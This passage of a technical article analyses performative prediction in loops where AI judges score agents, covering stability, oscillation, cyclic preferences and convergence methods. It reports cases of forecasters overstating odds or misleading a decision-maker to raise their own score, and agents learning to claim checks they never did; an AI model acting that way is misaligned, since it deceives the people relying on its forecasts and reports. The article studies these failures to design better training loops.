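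In the thoroughness loop with a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the stable judge expects 2 checks. If every agent delivers exactly 2, the judge makes no errors and is also optimal. If answers instead vary more when the judge demands more, with variance 0.2θ, the stable judge still expects 2 and gets 2 on average, but its mean squared error is 0.4. A judge that expects 1.6 gets 1.8 on average, so it is systematically wrong, yet its mean squared error is only 0.36. This judge is the performative optimum because it makes agents less thorough, and less thorough work is easier to score in this example.

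### The case for self-consistency

Researchers who study AI forecasters have developed this worry furthest. They start from proper scoring rules, which score a stated probability once the outcome is known and are designed so that an honest forecast has the highest expected score. One such rule, the logarithmic score, is also the usual training loss for language models when its sign is reversed. The design assumes that the forecast does not influence the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens when it does.

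An evaluator might forecast the chance p that an agent's code change will pass review. If the reviewers partly defer to it, the real chance could become f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p. Only a forecast of 60% then matches the chance it produces, and its expected squared error is 0.24. If the evaluator forecasts 80% instead, the real chance rises to 68% and the expected squared error falls to 0.232, because an outcome is easier to predict when its chance is further from 50%. An evaluator that minimises this error will therefore forecast 80%, overstating the chance by 12 percentage points.

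Treutlein and Hudson, in a post on the Alignment Forum, trace the problem to one term in a derivative. When the score is minus the squared error, its expected value changes with p at the rate

2(f(p) − p) + (2p − 1)·f′(p)

The first term pulls the forecast toward the truth. The second, the gain from influencing the outcome, pushes the forecast away from 50% whenever a higher forecast makes the outcome more likely. At 60%, the first term is zero and the second is 0.08, so the forecaster gains by going higher. At 80%, the terms are −0.24 and +0.24, so they cancel.

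A stop-gradient treats a quantity as a constant when computing a derivative. Applying one to f(p) deletes the second term, and what remains is zero only when f(p) = p. Treutlein and Hudson prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule (one where only the honest forecast scores highest), a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is honest in the sense that f(p) = p. They argue that forecasters of this kind are preferable because people can base decisions on their reports and because they don't choose among the possible self-fulfilling forecasts to serve their own goals.

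The code-review example is typical. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if f is a sufficiently smooth random function, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between the extremes is both honest and score-maximising. They also bound the error for two outcomes and squared-error scoring. If the steepest slope of f is α < 1, the best-scoring forecast p differs from the real chance by at most α·|p − ½| and from the honest forecast by at most α/(1 − α)·|p − ½|. In the code-review example these limits are 0.12 and 0.2, and the forecast of 80% reaches both.

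They then simulated forecasts over five outcomes, with 948 randomly drawn linear responses. The best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.100 from the true distribution and 0.152 from the honest forecast. The medians were lower, at 0.076 and 0.092, so a minority of cases with large distances raises the averages. These are toy models, and the influence of real forecasts on outcomes could be weaker or stronger than in the random matrices.

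A better scoring rule only partly solves the problem. If there are two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, some rule can make the error arbitrarily small. But that rule must penalize the same misstatement exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, which would make it very hard to train on. With three outcomes, no rule can reduce the error below a certain minimum, which is proportional to the forecaster's influence when that influence is weak.

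The same incentive appears when a decision-maker uses an evaluator's forecasts to choose between options. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm in which one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. Under the logarithmic score, an honest evaluator's expected score is −0.69. If the evaluator instead claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker chooses the worse one, and the evaluator's expected score rises to −0.56.

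Hudson trained small neural networks as forecasters in a simulated version of this problem, with eight actions and eight outcomes, using gradients that included the forecasts' influence on which action was chosen. Their accuracy on the chosen action kept rising while their accuracy across all actions fell, and the user's payoff levelled off early. Scoring each forecaster relative to a rival removed the incentive to steer the choice toward predictable outcomes, because a more predictable outcome helps both equally. With this scoring, payoffs continued to rise.

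Training may still favour models that exploit their influence, even when the gradient leaves that influence out. Treutlein and Hudson note that a search over training settings, scored by accumulated loss, would favour learning procedures that exploit their influence. By the same logic, developers who train agents against several rubrics and keep whichever judge then agrees best with its labels are selecting for judges that steer the agents, even if every judge was fitted by honest retraining.

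### The case for the optimum

A forecaster can be self-consistent and still be useless. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, describes an event whose probability is p + 0.01 when the forecast p is at most ½, and p − 0.01 otherwise. With repeated retraining, a forecast that starts at 0 rises by 0.01 a round until it reaches ½, then stays near there. No single forecast is stable, but a forecaster that randomizes evenly between ½ and a number just above it is right on average, and it passes every continuous test of calibration as closely as one likes if the second number is close enough to ½. Its expected squared error is about ¼, the same as for guessing a coin toss, while a constant forecast of 0 or 1 has an error of only 0.01.

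This example makes general-purpose guarantees of stability less appealing. Farina and Perdomo prove such a guarantee, but they leave open the question of which natural settings would also make their stable mixture optimal.

A self-consistent forecaster doesn't consider whether its forecasts lead to good outcomes, but defenders of stability can reply that squared error doesn't measure this either. Suppose a forecast of 0 means a bank run almost never happens, and a forecast of 1 means it happens 99% of the time. Both forecasts have the same tiny error, though the difference in outcomes matters a great deal. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI whose forecasts of a bank run are self-fulfilling at 10%, 60% and 90%. Retraining that starts above 60% settles at 90%, even though nobody intends it to.

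Another argument for the optimum is that influence is often the goal. A school that predicts which students will fail, and then helps them, wants its predictions to turn out wrong. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, show that the framework can express such aims through a loss that ignores the prediction and rewards only good outcomes. With that loss, the performative optimum is the model that produces the best outcomes. Stability can't help choose between models, because they all fit any data equally well and are therefore all stable. Developers of agents are in a similar position to the school, since they write a judge to change what agents do.

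The choice of target depends on what the loss measures. If it measures only the accuracy of scores or forecasts, aiming for the optimum encourages making the world easy to predict, so self-consistency is the safer aim. If it measures results that people want, ignoring influence means giving up the main way to achieve them, and can lead to the worst point, as in Miller and colleagues' example.

Even a developer who wants the optimum may struggle to find it. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the search generally requires exploring the whole distribution map. Miller and colleagues propose first estimating the map from data gathered by deploying various models, then minimising the performative risk that the estimate implies. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) avoids estimating a map by deploying models close to the current one and measuring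 how the data change. Its method provably approaches a stationary point, where the performative risk is nearly flat. But the risk is also flat at the worst point in the −0.25θ² example, so this guarantee alone does not rule out ending up there.

### When the loss is the judge's own

Both targets take the loss as given, and in many agent loops the loss contains only the judge's scores or labels that reward the same surface features. Suppose the judge in the thoroughness loop counts a check whenever an answer includes a sentence such as "I verified the total." Agents might verify the total before writing this, or they might have learned only to write the sentence. If such sentences are equally frequent in both cases, the judge records identical data for every θ, so the distribution map, stable point, performative risk and optimum are also identical, even though the quality of the work differs.

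No algorithm that uses this loss alone can distinguish the two worlds, even if it converges well and anticipates its own influence. In the production system that Wahi describes, a new prompt raised the pass rate but left precision at the actual task unchanged, so the system had moved some way toward the second world. To distinguish the worlds, the developers would have to add a term to the loss that depends on whether the total is right, such as a comparison with the correct figure.

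## How loops oscillate

A loop can have a stable point and never reach it. The one-number loop with b = −1 alternates forever because agents overcorrect by exactly as much as the judge has moved. Loops can also keep moving because the data change abruptly at a threshold, because a judge's preferences form a cycle, or because many learners influence the same data.

### A jump at a threshold

In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is squared error and θ lies between 0 and 1. Every data point is 1 when θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. When the data are 1, the best fit is θ = 1, which changes the data to 0. The best fit is then θ = 0, which changes the data back to 1. Repeated retraining therefore makes θ alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

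This loop has no stable point. Every refit produces either 0 or 1, and deploying either value produces data that the other fits best. Each refit perfectly matches the data already collected, but once deployed it has a loss of 1, the worst possible. The performative optimum is ½, with a loss of ¼.

Suppose a judge forecasts the probability that an agent's code changes will fail, and reviewers step in whenever the forecast is ½ or more. If each forecast matches the last observed failure rate, review prevents every failure, and all unreviewed changes fail, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1. A weaker effect can also cause oscillation. With failure rates of 70% without review and 30% with it, the forecast alternates between 0.7 and 0.3. But if review only lowers the rate from 90% to 60%, a forecast of 0.6 is stable, because it triggers the review that makes it true. The loop has no stable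 point only when review lowers the failure rate from ½ or more to below ½.

Farina and Perdomo cite a real example of such a jump in Wisconsin public schools. Students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff get extra help, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

Smoothing the jump restores a stable point, but retraining still doesn't converge to it. If the data in Perdomo and colleagues' example fell from 1 to 0 in a straight line as θ rose from 0.4 to 0.6, then ½ would be stable. Retraining from 0.51 would still give 0.45, 0.75 and 0, then alternate between 1 and 0. If each update instead moves only a tenth of the way to the refitted value, the smoothed loop converges to ½. With the sharp threshold, the same small steps end up alternating between about 0.47 and 0.53, where the loss is 0.28.

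### Judges whose preferences form a cycle

A judge has cyclic, or intransitive, preferences if it prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A panel can have cyclic preferences even when each member is consistent. If three graders rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, the panel prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. A single judge can have cyclic preferences if it attends to a different quality in each comparison.

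*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such cycles when GPT-4-Turbo compared answers in pairs, generally more often when the models under comparison were close in quality. This is a problem for iterated training, where successive versions of an agent often give answers of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was less consistent throughout.

The intransitivity rate can also be low. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 0.020 for one set of GPT-4o labels, whereas a judge that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. In the same study, having the judge reason in writing first made its pairwise verdicts more accurate but more intransitive.

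Counts of cycles should be interpreted with care because a cycle may come from chance. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three models rank homeless households for services and emergency patients for treatment, and measured consistency within one run of comparisons separately from agreement between runs. Llama's comparisons had the fewest cycles within a run, but Qwen's rankings agreed best from run to run. In a feedback loop, contradictions that differ from run to run should largely average out, and only a cycle that recurs can keep the agent oscillating.

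### The update, step by step

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what repeated training does under a fixed judge with such preferences. Its main case is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which trains a model on pairwise comparisons without a separate reward model.

Take one prompt with a finite list of possible answers. The policy π gives the probability of each answer, and P_ij is the probability that the judge prefers answer i to answer j. If competing answers come from a distribution μ, then (Pμ)_i is the average win rate of answer i. IPO looks for the policy that maximises

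Σ π_i·(Pμ)_i − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the policy's average win rate, and the second penalizes departures from a reference policy π_ref. A larger β means a weaker penalty and bolder updates. (This β has nothing to do with the smoothness constant in ρ.)

To solve the problem, consider moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another. At the maximum no such move can help, so the quantity

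(Pμ)_i − (1/β)·log(π_i / π_ref,i)

must be equal for all answers. Call the common value c. Solving for π_i gives π_ref,i·exp(β(Pμ)_i − βc), and since the factor containing c only makes the probabilities add up to 1,

new policy ∝ reference × softmax(βPμ)

where softmax means exponentiating each entry and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Each answer's probability under the reference is thus multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its win rate.

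Now let A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, each with probability ½ + a. The win rates are

- A: ½ + a(μ_B − μ_C)
- B: ½ + a(μ_C − μ_A)
- C: ½ + a(μ_A − μ_B)

Take a = 0.3 and β = 10, keep the reference at equal shares, and draw the competing answers from the current policy. From shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the win rates are 0.50 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.53 for C. C therefore gains most in the first round:

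| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 2 | 17% | 43% | 40% |
| 3 | 32% | 56% | 13% |
| 4 | 77% | 12% | 10% |
| 5 | 13% | 2% | 86% |
| 6 | 1% | 86% | 14% |
| 7 | 85% | 14% | 1% |

When answer A is common, answer C wins most often. Once C has taken over, answer B wins most often, and once B has taken over, A does. The swings grow until one answer dominates each round, and the lead keeps changing in the same order.

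From round 4 to round 7, each new policy beats the one before it in 66% to 69% of comparisons, but the round 7 policy wins only 48% of the time against the round 4 policy. A developer who tested each version only against its predecessor would see steady progress and miss the lack of improvement over round 4.

### When the cycle persists

Chen and colleagues add two settings that developers control. The first, λ, is the share of competing answers that come from the current policy (on-policy sampling) instead of a fixed source. The second, α, sets how closely the reference follows the policy. At α = 0 the reference never changes, and at α = 1 developers replace it with the latest policy every round. At values in between, the reference is a geometric blend of the latest policy and the original reference.

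With equal shares as both the original reference and the fixed source, equal shares are also a fixed point of the three-answer loop. A small deviation from them changes in two ways each round. The refreshed reference preserves a fraction α of it, and the cycle adds a sideways push βλa/√3 times as long. The two act at right angles, so by Pythagoras the squared length of the deviation is multiplied by

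α² + a²β²λ²/3

If this is above 1, the deviation grows and the policy circles the fixed point without settling. In the traced example it is 3.

Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee of convergence for any preferences. The loop approaches a single policy from every starting point if

α + (βλ/2)·‖P − ½‖ < 1

where ‖P − ½‖ is the spectral norm of the matrix left after subtracting ½ from every entry of P. It is zero if the judge is indifferent between all answers, and a√3 for the three-answer cycle. The proof shows that the update is a contraction, as in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem. For a = 0.3, the two conditions give these limits on βλ:

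| α | Sure to converge if βλ is below | Oscillates if βλ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | no guarantee | 0 |

Between the two limits, policies that start close enough to equal shares return to them, but the theorem gives no guarantee for other starting points. The last row, where the reference is always the latest policy, matters most in practice. In that case, any amount of on-policy sampling makes the fixed point unstable. Caution only slows the growth of a deviation, which takes about 47 rounds to double when α = 1 and βλ = 1.

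The guarantee is hard to use when there are many possible answers. It covers every judge with K answers only if α + βλ(K − 1)/4 < 1. For a thousand answers and α = 0, βλ must stay below about 0.004, which means either the updates are tiny or nearly all the competing answers come from a fixed source.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a closely related and widely used method, behaves similarly. It oscillates when α² + 16a²β²λ²/3 ≥ 1. With β = 10, λ = 1 and a fixed reference, it oscillates even if each winning answer in a preference cycle is preferred only 55% of the time.

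### When the policy collapses instead

If the judge has a consistent ranking, the same updates can concentrate the policy on one answer. Chen and colleagues call this entropy collapse, where entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability across answers.

Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and the judge prefers A to B 80% of the time. A's average win rate is then 0.3 higher than B's, whatever mix of the two they are compared against, so λ makes no difference. Each round adds 0.3β to the logarithm of A's odds, and the reference pulls those log odds part of the way back. If the original reference gives A and B equal shares, the log odds settle at 0.3β/(1 − α). With β = 1, A's final share is 57% for α = 0 and 95% for α = 0.9. For α = 1, its share tends to 100%.

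For longer lists, Chen and colleagues assume strong transitivity, meaning the judge's preference between two answers is at least as strong as its preference between any closer pair in the ranking. If neighbouring answers also differ in their win rates, the top answer has probability 1 in the limit when α = 1. When α is below 1, every answer still has a nonzero probability, but the top answer's probability approaches 1 as βλ/(1 − α) grows.

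They argue that a more diverse reference can't fundamentally prevent this, because repeated updates dilute its influence. In the two-answer example with α = 0.9, an original reference that favours B by 73% to 27% lowers A's final share only from 95% to 88%.

### Tests on preference data

To test these predictions, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of 35,331 model responses that people scored for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each prompt. For every pair, they picked one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference in scores on that quality into a probability that one response would be preferred to the other. Of the 7,497 sets of four responses, 118 contained a cycle and 4,924 were strongly transitive.

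They then ran the IPO update for 3,000 rounds on each of these sets. In the cyclic sets, the average size of the swings grew with both α and βλ, but it varied a lot between sets, so a cycle in the preferences doesn't guarantee a large oscillation. In the strongly transitive sets, raising either α or βλ drove entropy close to zero. The same kinds of behaviour appeared in further runs on one set of each kind, where they estimated the preferences from only five simulated comparisons per pair.

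These experiments are better evidence about what cycles do than about how common they are. The random choice of quality created the cycles, yet they appeared in under 2% of the sets. A judge that weighed the five scores the same way every time would have produced none. The experiments also updated probabilities over four fixed answers rather than training a language model, so they can't show how an agent that writes new answers each round would behave.

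### Several learners, one source of data

Oscillation can also come from the number of learners. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies n learners who predict the same outcome and jointly shift it. In one example, several hedge funds forecast a price and move it by trading on their forecasts.

In their model, the outcome is

y = (θ₀ − L₁θ₁ − … − Lₙθₙ)·x + noise

where x is a list of features, θᵢ is learner i's model and Lᵢ its influence, such as a fund's capital. The minus signs mean that predictions push the outcome the other way, as in the one-number loop with negative b. Each model is a set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. In every round, each learner multiplies each weight by exp(−η × gradient), where η is the learning rate, and rescales them to sum to 1.

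In this loop, the stable models are the same as the optimal ones, and there is exactly one such model if no feature is redundant. Piliouras and Yu prove that, for given influences, the learners converge to it if their learning rates are small enough, all starting weights are positive, and the fixed points meet some technical conditions.

With two features that aren't too strongly correlated and a shared, fixed learning rate, the loop becomes chaotic once total influence L = L₁ + … + Lₙ is large enough. A single very influential learner can make L this large, and so can enough small ones, however cautious each one is.

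Following Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, chaos here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two runs repeatedly come arbitrarily close but never stay close. The proof shows that the loop has a cycle that repeats every three rounds. In a loop with one variable, such a cycle implies cycles of every other length as well as chaos.

In Piliouras and Yu's simulation, all learners start from the same model, so one number p, the weight on the first feature, describes them all:

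p(next) = p / (p + (1 − p)·exp(20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7)))

The stable point is 0.7. Near it, each round multiplies the loop's distance from that point by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), so the loop settles there only if η(1 + L) is below about 0.48. With η = 0.05, the loop converged for L = 1.4 and was chaotic for L = 14. Lowering η to 0.001 made it converge for L = 14 as well. Both convergence and chaos also occurred when the learners estimated their gradients from small samples.

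If every learner had an influence of 0.7 and used η = 0.05, a group of twelve could settle at the stable point, but a group of thirteen could not. In the chaotic case, runs that start at p = 0.200 and p = 0.201 stay within 0.02 of each other for twelve rounds, but by round 17 the first is at 0.52 and the second is at 0.36.

A similar problem could arise if several companies refit their judges on outputs from agents that train against all of those judges. Each company might test its own update and find it safe, even though the companies' combined influence is too large. This is an inference from the model, and it applies only if agents move away from what the judges expect.

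### Why no method finds stable points quickly in general

Plain retraining can fail when the feedback strength ρ is 1 or more, and a better algorithm is unlikely to solve this problem in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete when ρ is just above 1.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. In the standard example, there is an enormous collection of one-way paths and a rule that gives the neighbours of any location. The task is to find an end, given the start of one path. That path must end because the collection is finite, but following it may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every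 other problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game is also PPAD-complete, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it.

The proof disguises hard problems as retraining loops. Let T be a map whose fixed points are hard to find, and suppose that the data produced by a model x sit at

g(x) = (1 − s)·x + s·T(x)

With squared error, the refitted model is g(x), so a model is stable exactly when T leaves it unchanged. If s is small, g barely moves x, and ρ is only slightly above 1. But approximate solutions must then be more precise, because if g moves a model by δ, T moves it by δ/s. The problem therefore becomes hard at values of ρ closer to 1 as the required precision increases. For a precision of 0.001, Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness for ρ up to about 1.07, even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly.

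The problem is tractable when ρ is slightly closer to 1. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for ρ up to 1 plus a margin proportional to δ⁴, and earlier work by Jelena Diakonikolas implies a slower one for a margin proportional to δ. Both algorithms differ from plain retraining.

A second result, which doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD, concerns algorithms that can learn about the loop only by proposing a model and seeing what retraining returns. In the worst case, such an algorithm needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Retraining is one such algorithm, so some loops just above ρ = 1 have a stable point that retraining cannot reach in any practical number of rounds.

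These results rule out a general guarantee that loops with ρ above 1 will settle quickly. A particular loop may still settle, as the capped thoroughness loop does even though its ρ is above 1. Hardness results concern the worst cases, and loops between agents and judges may have structure that makes them easier. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find stable points in standard strategic classification, where people adjust their features to suit a classifier, but they suspect that it may be easier.

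The results also apply only to a single stable model, not to Farina and Perdomo's stable mixtures, which exist, at least approximately, even in the threshold example.

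## Making a loop converge when feedback is strong

When the feedback strength ρ is 1 or more, developers can still try to make a loop settle by changing how they retrain. They can move only part of the way to each refit, add a penalty to the loss, reuse data from earlier rounds, or deploy a random choice among several models. Which method works depends on how the loop fails. For example, the one-number loop θ(next) = a + bθ has ρ = 1.2 whether b is −1.2 or 1.2, but every refit overshoots the stable point when b = −1.2 and moves further away from it when b = 1.2.

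### Partial updates

A partial update, also called damping, moves the model a fraction η of the way from its current value to the refitted one:

θ(next) = (1 − η)θ + η(a + bθ)

As with the small gradient steps described earlier, each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by 1 − η(1 − b). For b = −1.2 and η = ½, the factor is −0.1, so a loop that would otherwise diverge gets ten times closer to its stable point every round. With a = 1 and a start at 0, its first values are 0, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455. For b = 1.2, no step size makes the loop converge, and a smaller step only makes it diverge more slowly.

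With damping, this loop converges exactly when b is below 1 and η is below 2/(1 − b). Strong overcorrection therefore requires very small steps. If b is −9, for example, η must be below 0.2. A developer who doesn't know b has to assume a low value and take small steps, which slows convergence needlessly if b is actually higher. With η = 0.05, a loop with b = 0.5 closes 2.5% of the remaining distance per round, while full retraining would close half of it.

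With many parameters, the condition b < 1 becomes a condition on direction. A standard result, which *A Contraction Theory Approach to Optimization Algorithms from Acceleration Flows* (2021) connects to contraction, implies that small enough steps converge if, for some c > 0 and all models θ and φ,

(G(θ) − G(φ))·(θ − φ) ≤ (1 − c)‖θ − φ‖²

where G is the refit, as before, and G doesn't change too abruptly. Retraining may throw two models sideways or past each other as hard as it likes, provided that it doesn't push them apart along the line between them. The three-answer preference cycle traced earlier is a case of sideways movement. Each round there turned a small deviation from equal shares by a right angle and made it about 1.7 times as long. Moving a quarter of the way to each new policy would instead shrink a small deviation by about 13% per round.

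When ρ is exactly 1, a refit never increases the distance between two models, but it may not reduce it either. Bauschke and Gao (2024), in *On a result by Baillon, Bruck, and Reich*, credit Mark Krasnosel'skiĭ and W. Robert Mann with the much older result that damped steps can still find a fixed point of such a map. *The Geometry of Monotone Operator Splitting Methods* (2023) states two conditions for this, that a fixed point exists and that the sum of η(1 − η) over all rounds is infinite. A constant half step meets the second condition, as do steps that shrink like 1/t, but steps that shrink like 1/t² don't and may stop short of a fixed point. The loop with a = b = 1 has no fixed point, so damping can't bring it to one.

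Developers can also damp a loop by adding (λ/2)‖θ − θₜ‖² to the loss, where θₜ is the model now in use. With the loss ½(y − θ)², this is a partial update with η = 1/(1 + λ). The penalty is zero when the model doesn't change, so the stable points stay the same. Khorsandi and colleagues derived convergence rates for this version under Perdomo and colleagues' assumptions and found no improvement over plain retraining. This is consistent with the example with b = −1.2, because those assumptions involve only ρ, which is the same for overshooting and for running away.

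### A penalty and a stable signal

Developers have to weaken the feedback itself to stop a runaway loop. Hardt does this by penalizing large predictions, and assumes that part of the outcome, which Hardt calls a stable signal, doesn't depend on the model. For example, suppose a platform predicts how long people will watch a video. The video's quality affects watch time whatever the platform predicts, but the platform also shows videos with high predictions more prominently, which raises their watch time. In the thoroughness loop, the stable signal is a, the number of checks that agents would deliver if the judge expected none.

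Let fₜ(x) be the current prediction for item x, and suppose that the average outcome is m = s(x) + b·fₜ(x), where s is the stable signal and b the feedback coefficient (β in Hardt's notation). The next model minimises the average of

(f(x) − Y)² + δ·f(x)²

where Y is the outcome and δ sets the size of the penalty. For a single x, a prediction v contributes (v − m)² + δv², plus a constant. The derivative, 2(v − m) + 2δv, is zero at v = m/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore gives

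fₜ₊₁(x) = (s(x) + b·fₜ(x)) / (1 + δ)

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by b/(1 + δ), so the loop converges from every starting point exactly when |b| < 1 + δ. The limit is s/(1 + δ − b). This still holds if deployment changes how common each kind of item is, as long as no kind disappears, because the best prediction for one x doesn't depend on how often the others occur. In terms of the contraction theorem, the penalty multiplies the curvature of the loss by 1 + δ, which divides ρ by 1 + δ.

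With s = 1, b = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the factor is 0.8 and the judge's predictions run 0, 0.67, 1.2, 1.63 and so on toward 3.33. This limit differs from the original problem's fixed point of −5, and it is also inaccurate as a prediction, because a judge that expects 3.33 checks gets 1 + 1.2 × 3.33 = 5. At the limit, the prediction is always 1/(1 + δ) of the outcome, here two thirds. A larger penalty speeds up convergence but makes the prediction a smaller share of the outcome. With δ = 2.4, the factor falls to 0.35, and the judge ends up expecting 0.45 checks while agents deliver 1.55.

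Someone who knows b can recover the original stable point by multiplying the penalised limit by (1 + δ − b)/(1 − b). In this example the multiplier is −1.5, which gives −5. This is the correct stable point, but it is useless as a count of checks because a count can't be negative. The direction of the penalised limit is more useful, because it matches the direction of the stable signal. If b is the same for every item, all predictions are too high or too low by the same factor, so ranking items by prediction also ranks them by signal.

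That ranking can fail when the strength of feedback differs between items. Suppose documentaries have a signal of 2 and get no boost from prominence, while short clips have a signal of 1 and b = 1.2. With δ = 0.5, the predictions settle at 1.33 for documentaries and 3.33 for clips. Hardt analyzes such cases and finds that the loop still converges if the largest |b| is below 1 + δ, but the resulting predictions need not align with the signal. A judge would have this problem if agents found it easier to respond to its expectations about length than to those about accuracy.

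If only the ranking matters, developers can rescale the model to a fixed size before each deployment instead of penalising it. Write the signal as strength α times a direction of length 1, and let φₜ be the angle between the deployed model and that direction. Hardt proves that, for any b ≥ 0 and any start not exactly opposite the signal,

tan(φₜ/2) ≤ (b/(α + b))ᵗ · tan(φ₀/2)

If the model's own influence is nine times as strong as the signal, the factor is 0.9. A model that starts at right angles to the signal is then within about 11 degrees of it after 22 rounds. This theorem assumes that feedback is positive and the same everywhere. The model also no longer predicts absolute levels.

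Without a stable signal, the penalised loop shrinks to predicting zero for every item, and the rescaled loop keeps whatever ranking it started with. In Hardt's account of language models trained on their own output, a share λ of each round's data comes from the latest model and the rest is real text. Each round multiplies the model's distance from the real distribution by λ. If λ = 0.9, the distance falls tenfold in 22 rounds, but if λ = 1, the model stays where it started, apart from sampling error, which this analysis leaves out.

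Adding data from outside the loop can also make the loop converge, without a penalty. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) proves that ρ is proportional to the share of the data that responds to the model. In the one-number loop with b = 1.2, replacing a quarter of the agents' outputs with outside examples lowers the factor to 0.9. The loop then settles on a compromise between the two sources, and the compromise moves whenever the outside data change.

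### Reusing past data

Plain retraining uses only the latest data. Khorsandi and colleagues study affine risk minimizers, which refit the model on a weighted combination of the data from earlier rounds, with weights that add up to 1. These methods have the same stable points as plain retraining because once the model has stopped changing, every dataset in the combination comes from the same model.

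The main positive result is that averaging the last two datasets raises the limit on √ε·M/γ for guaranteed convergence from 1 to about 1.155. This applies to the version of the theory that suits neural networks, where the loss is strongly convex in the predictions, and requires a slightly stronger assumption about sensitivity. The limit falls to 1.08 when averaging three datasets, 1 for five, and below 1 for six or more.

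Long averages performed better in the experiments than the theorem implies. In a credit-scoring simulation where some applicants redraw the features they can change, Khorsandi and colleagues measured how much each deployment changed the model's loss. Averaging two datasets instead of using one cut this change by nearly half, particularly in early rounds, and longer windows cut it further, with diminishing gains. Memory use and time per round grow in proportion to the window's length.

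The one-number loop shows what kind of failure this can fix. If developers refit on the last two rounds,

θₜ₊₁ = a + b(θₜ + θₜ₋₁)/2

and the loop converges for b between −2 and 1. For b = −1.2 the distance from the stable point shrinks by about 23% per round in the long run, but for b = 1.2 it grows by 13%. Averaging therefore does much the same job as damping. The resemblance is exact when developers refit on all past data, because the new average is

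θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (a + bθₜ − θₜ)/t

which is a partial update with η = 1/t. It eventually handles any b below 1, without the developer having to choose a step size, but the distance shrinks only like t^−(1−b). For b = 0.9, a hundred rounds reduce it by only about 41%.

Keeping old data can slow recovery from a bad start even more when the model generated most of that data. Hardt's language-model loop with 10% real text took 22 rounds to reduce the error tenfold. If developers instead keep all the old text and add new text in the same proportions, the error after t rounds falls like t^−0.1, so a tenfold reduction takes on the order of ten billion rounds.

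Any scheme of this kind can also gain only so much. Khorsandi and colleagues construct a loop that satisfies Perdomo and colleagues' assumptions and on which no affine risk minimizer shrinks the error faster than (ρ/2)ᵗ, up to a constant. The loop has a long row of parameters, each affecting only its own data and the data for the next in line. An outside push reaches only the first parameter directly. After t rounds, no combination of the collected data contains anything about the parameters the push hasn't reached, so the error is at least what remains to be learned about them. Adding a penalty on movement doesn't help. For ρ = 0.9, retraining needs up to 44 rounds to reduce the error to 1%. The lower bound would allow about 6, but nobody has shown that a method can be that fast.

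### Randomising over models

Some loops have no stable model to converge to. Farina and Perdomo settle for a stable mixture of models instead, and they prove that a large family of ordinary learning algorithms produces one no matter how the data respond to the model.

A learner's regret is the total loss of the models it used, minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round tends to zero for every possible sequence of losses, including one chosen by an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. Suppose a deterministic no-regret algorithm produces θ₁, …, θ_T, and let the mixture μ pick one of these models uniformly at random. Then, on average over the samples, no fixed model beats μ by more than Regret_T/T on the data that μ produces.

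The proof compares μ with an arbitrary fixed model θ*:

1. On the data that μ produces, the expected advantage of θ* is the average, over all rounds, of how much better θ* would do than θₜ on data from D(θₜ).
2. The learner saw only one sample zₜ from D(θₜ) in each round. It had fixed θₜ before that sample arrived, so the advantage of θ* on zₜ differs from its expected value by an error that averages zero, whatever happened earlier. (A sequence of such errors is called a martingale difference sequence.)
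3. On the samples themselves, the total advantage of θ* is at most Regret_T, by the definition of regret. Dividing by T gives the bound.

The third step works because the guarantee already covers an opponent who reacts to the model. A population that reacts to a deployed model, however abruptly, can't harm the learner more than that opponent could.

Retraining on the latest data alone is not a no-regret algorithm, and the threshold example shows how badly it can do. In that loop the data are 1 when θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. The table compares it with refitting on all past data, from a start at 0:

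| Round | Model, latest data only | Loss | Model, all past data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.444 |
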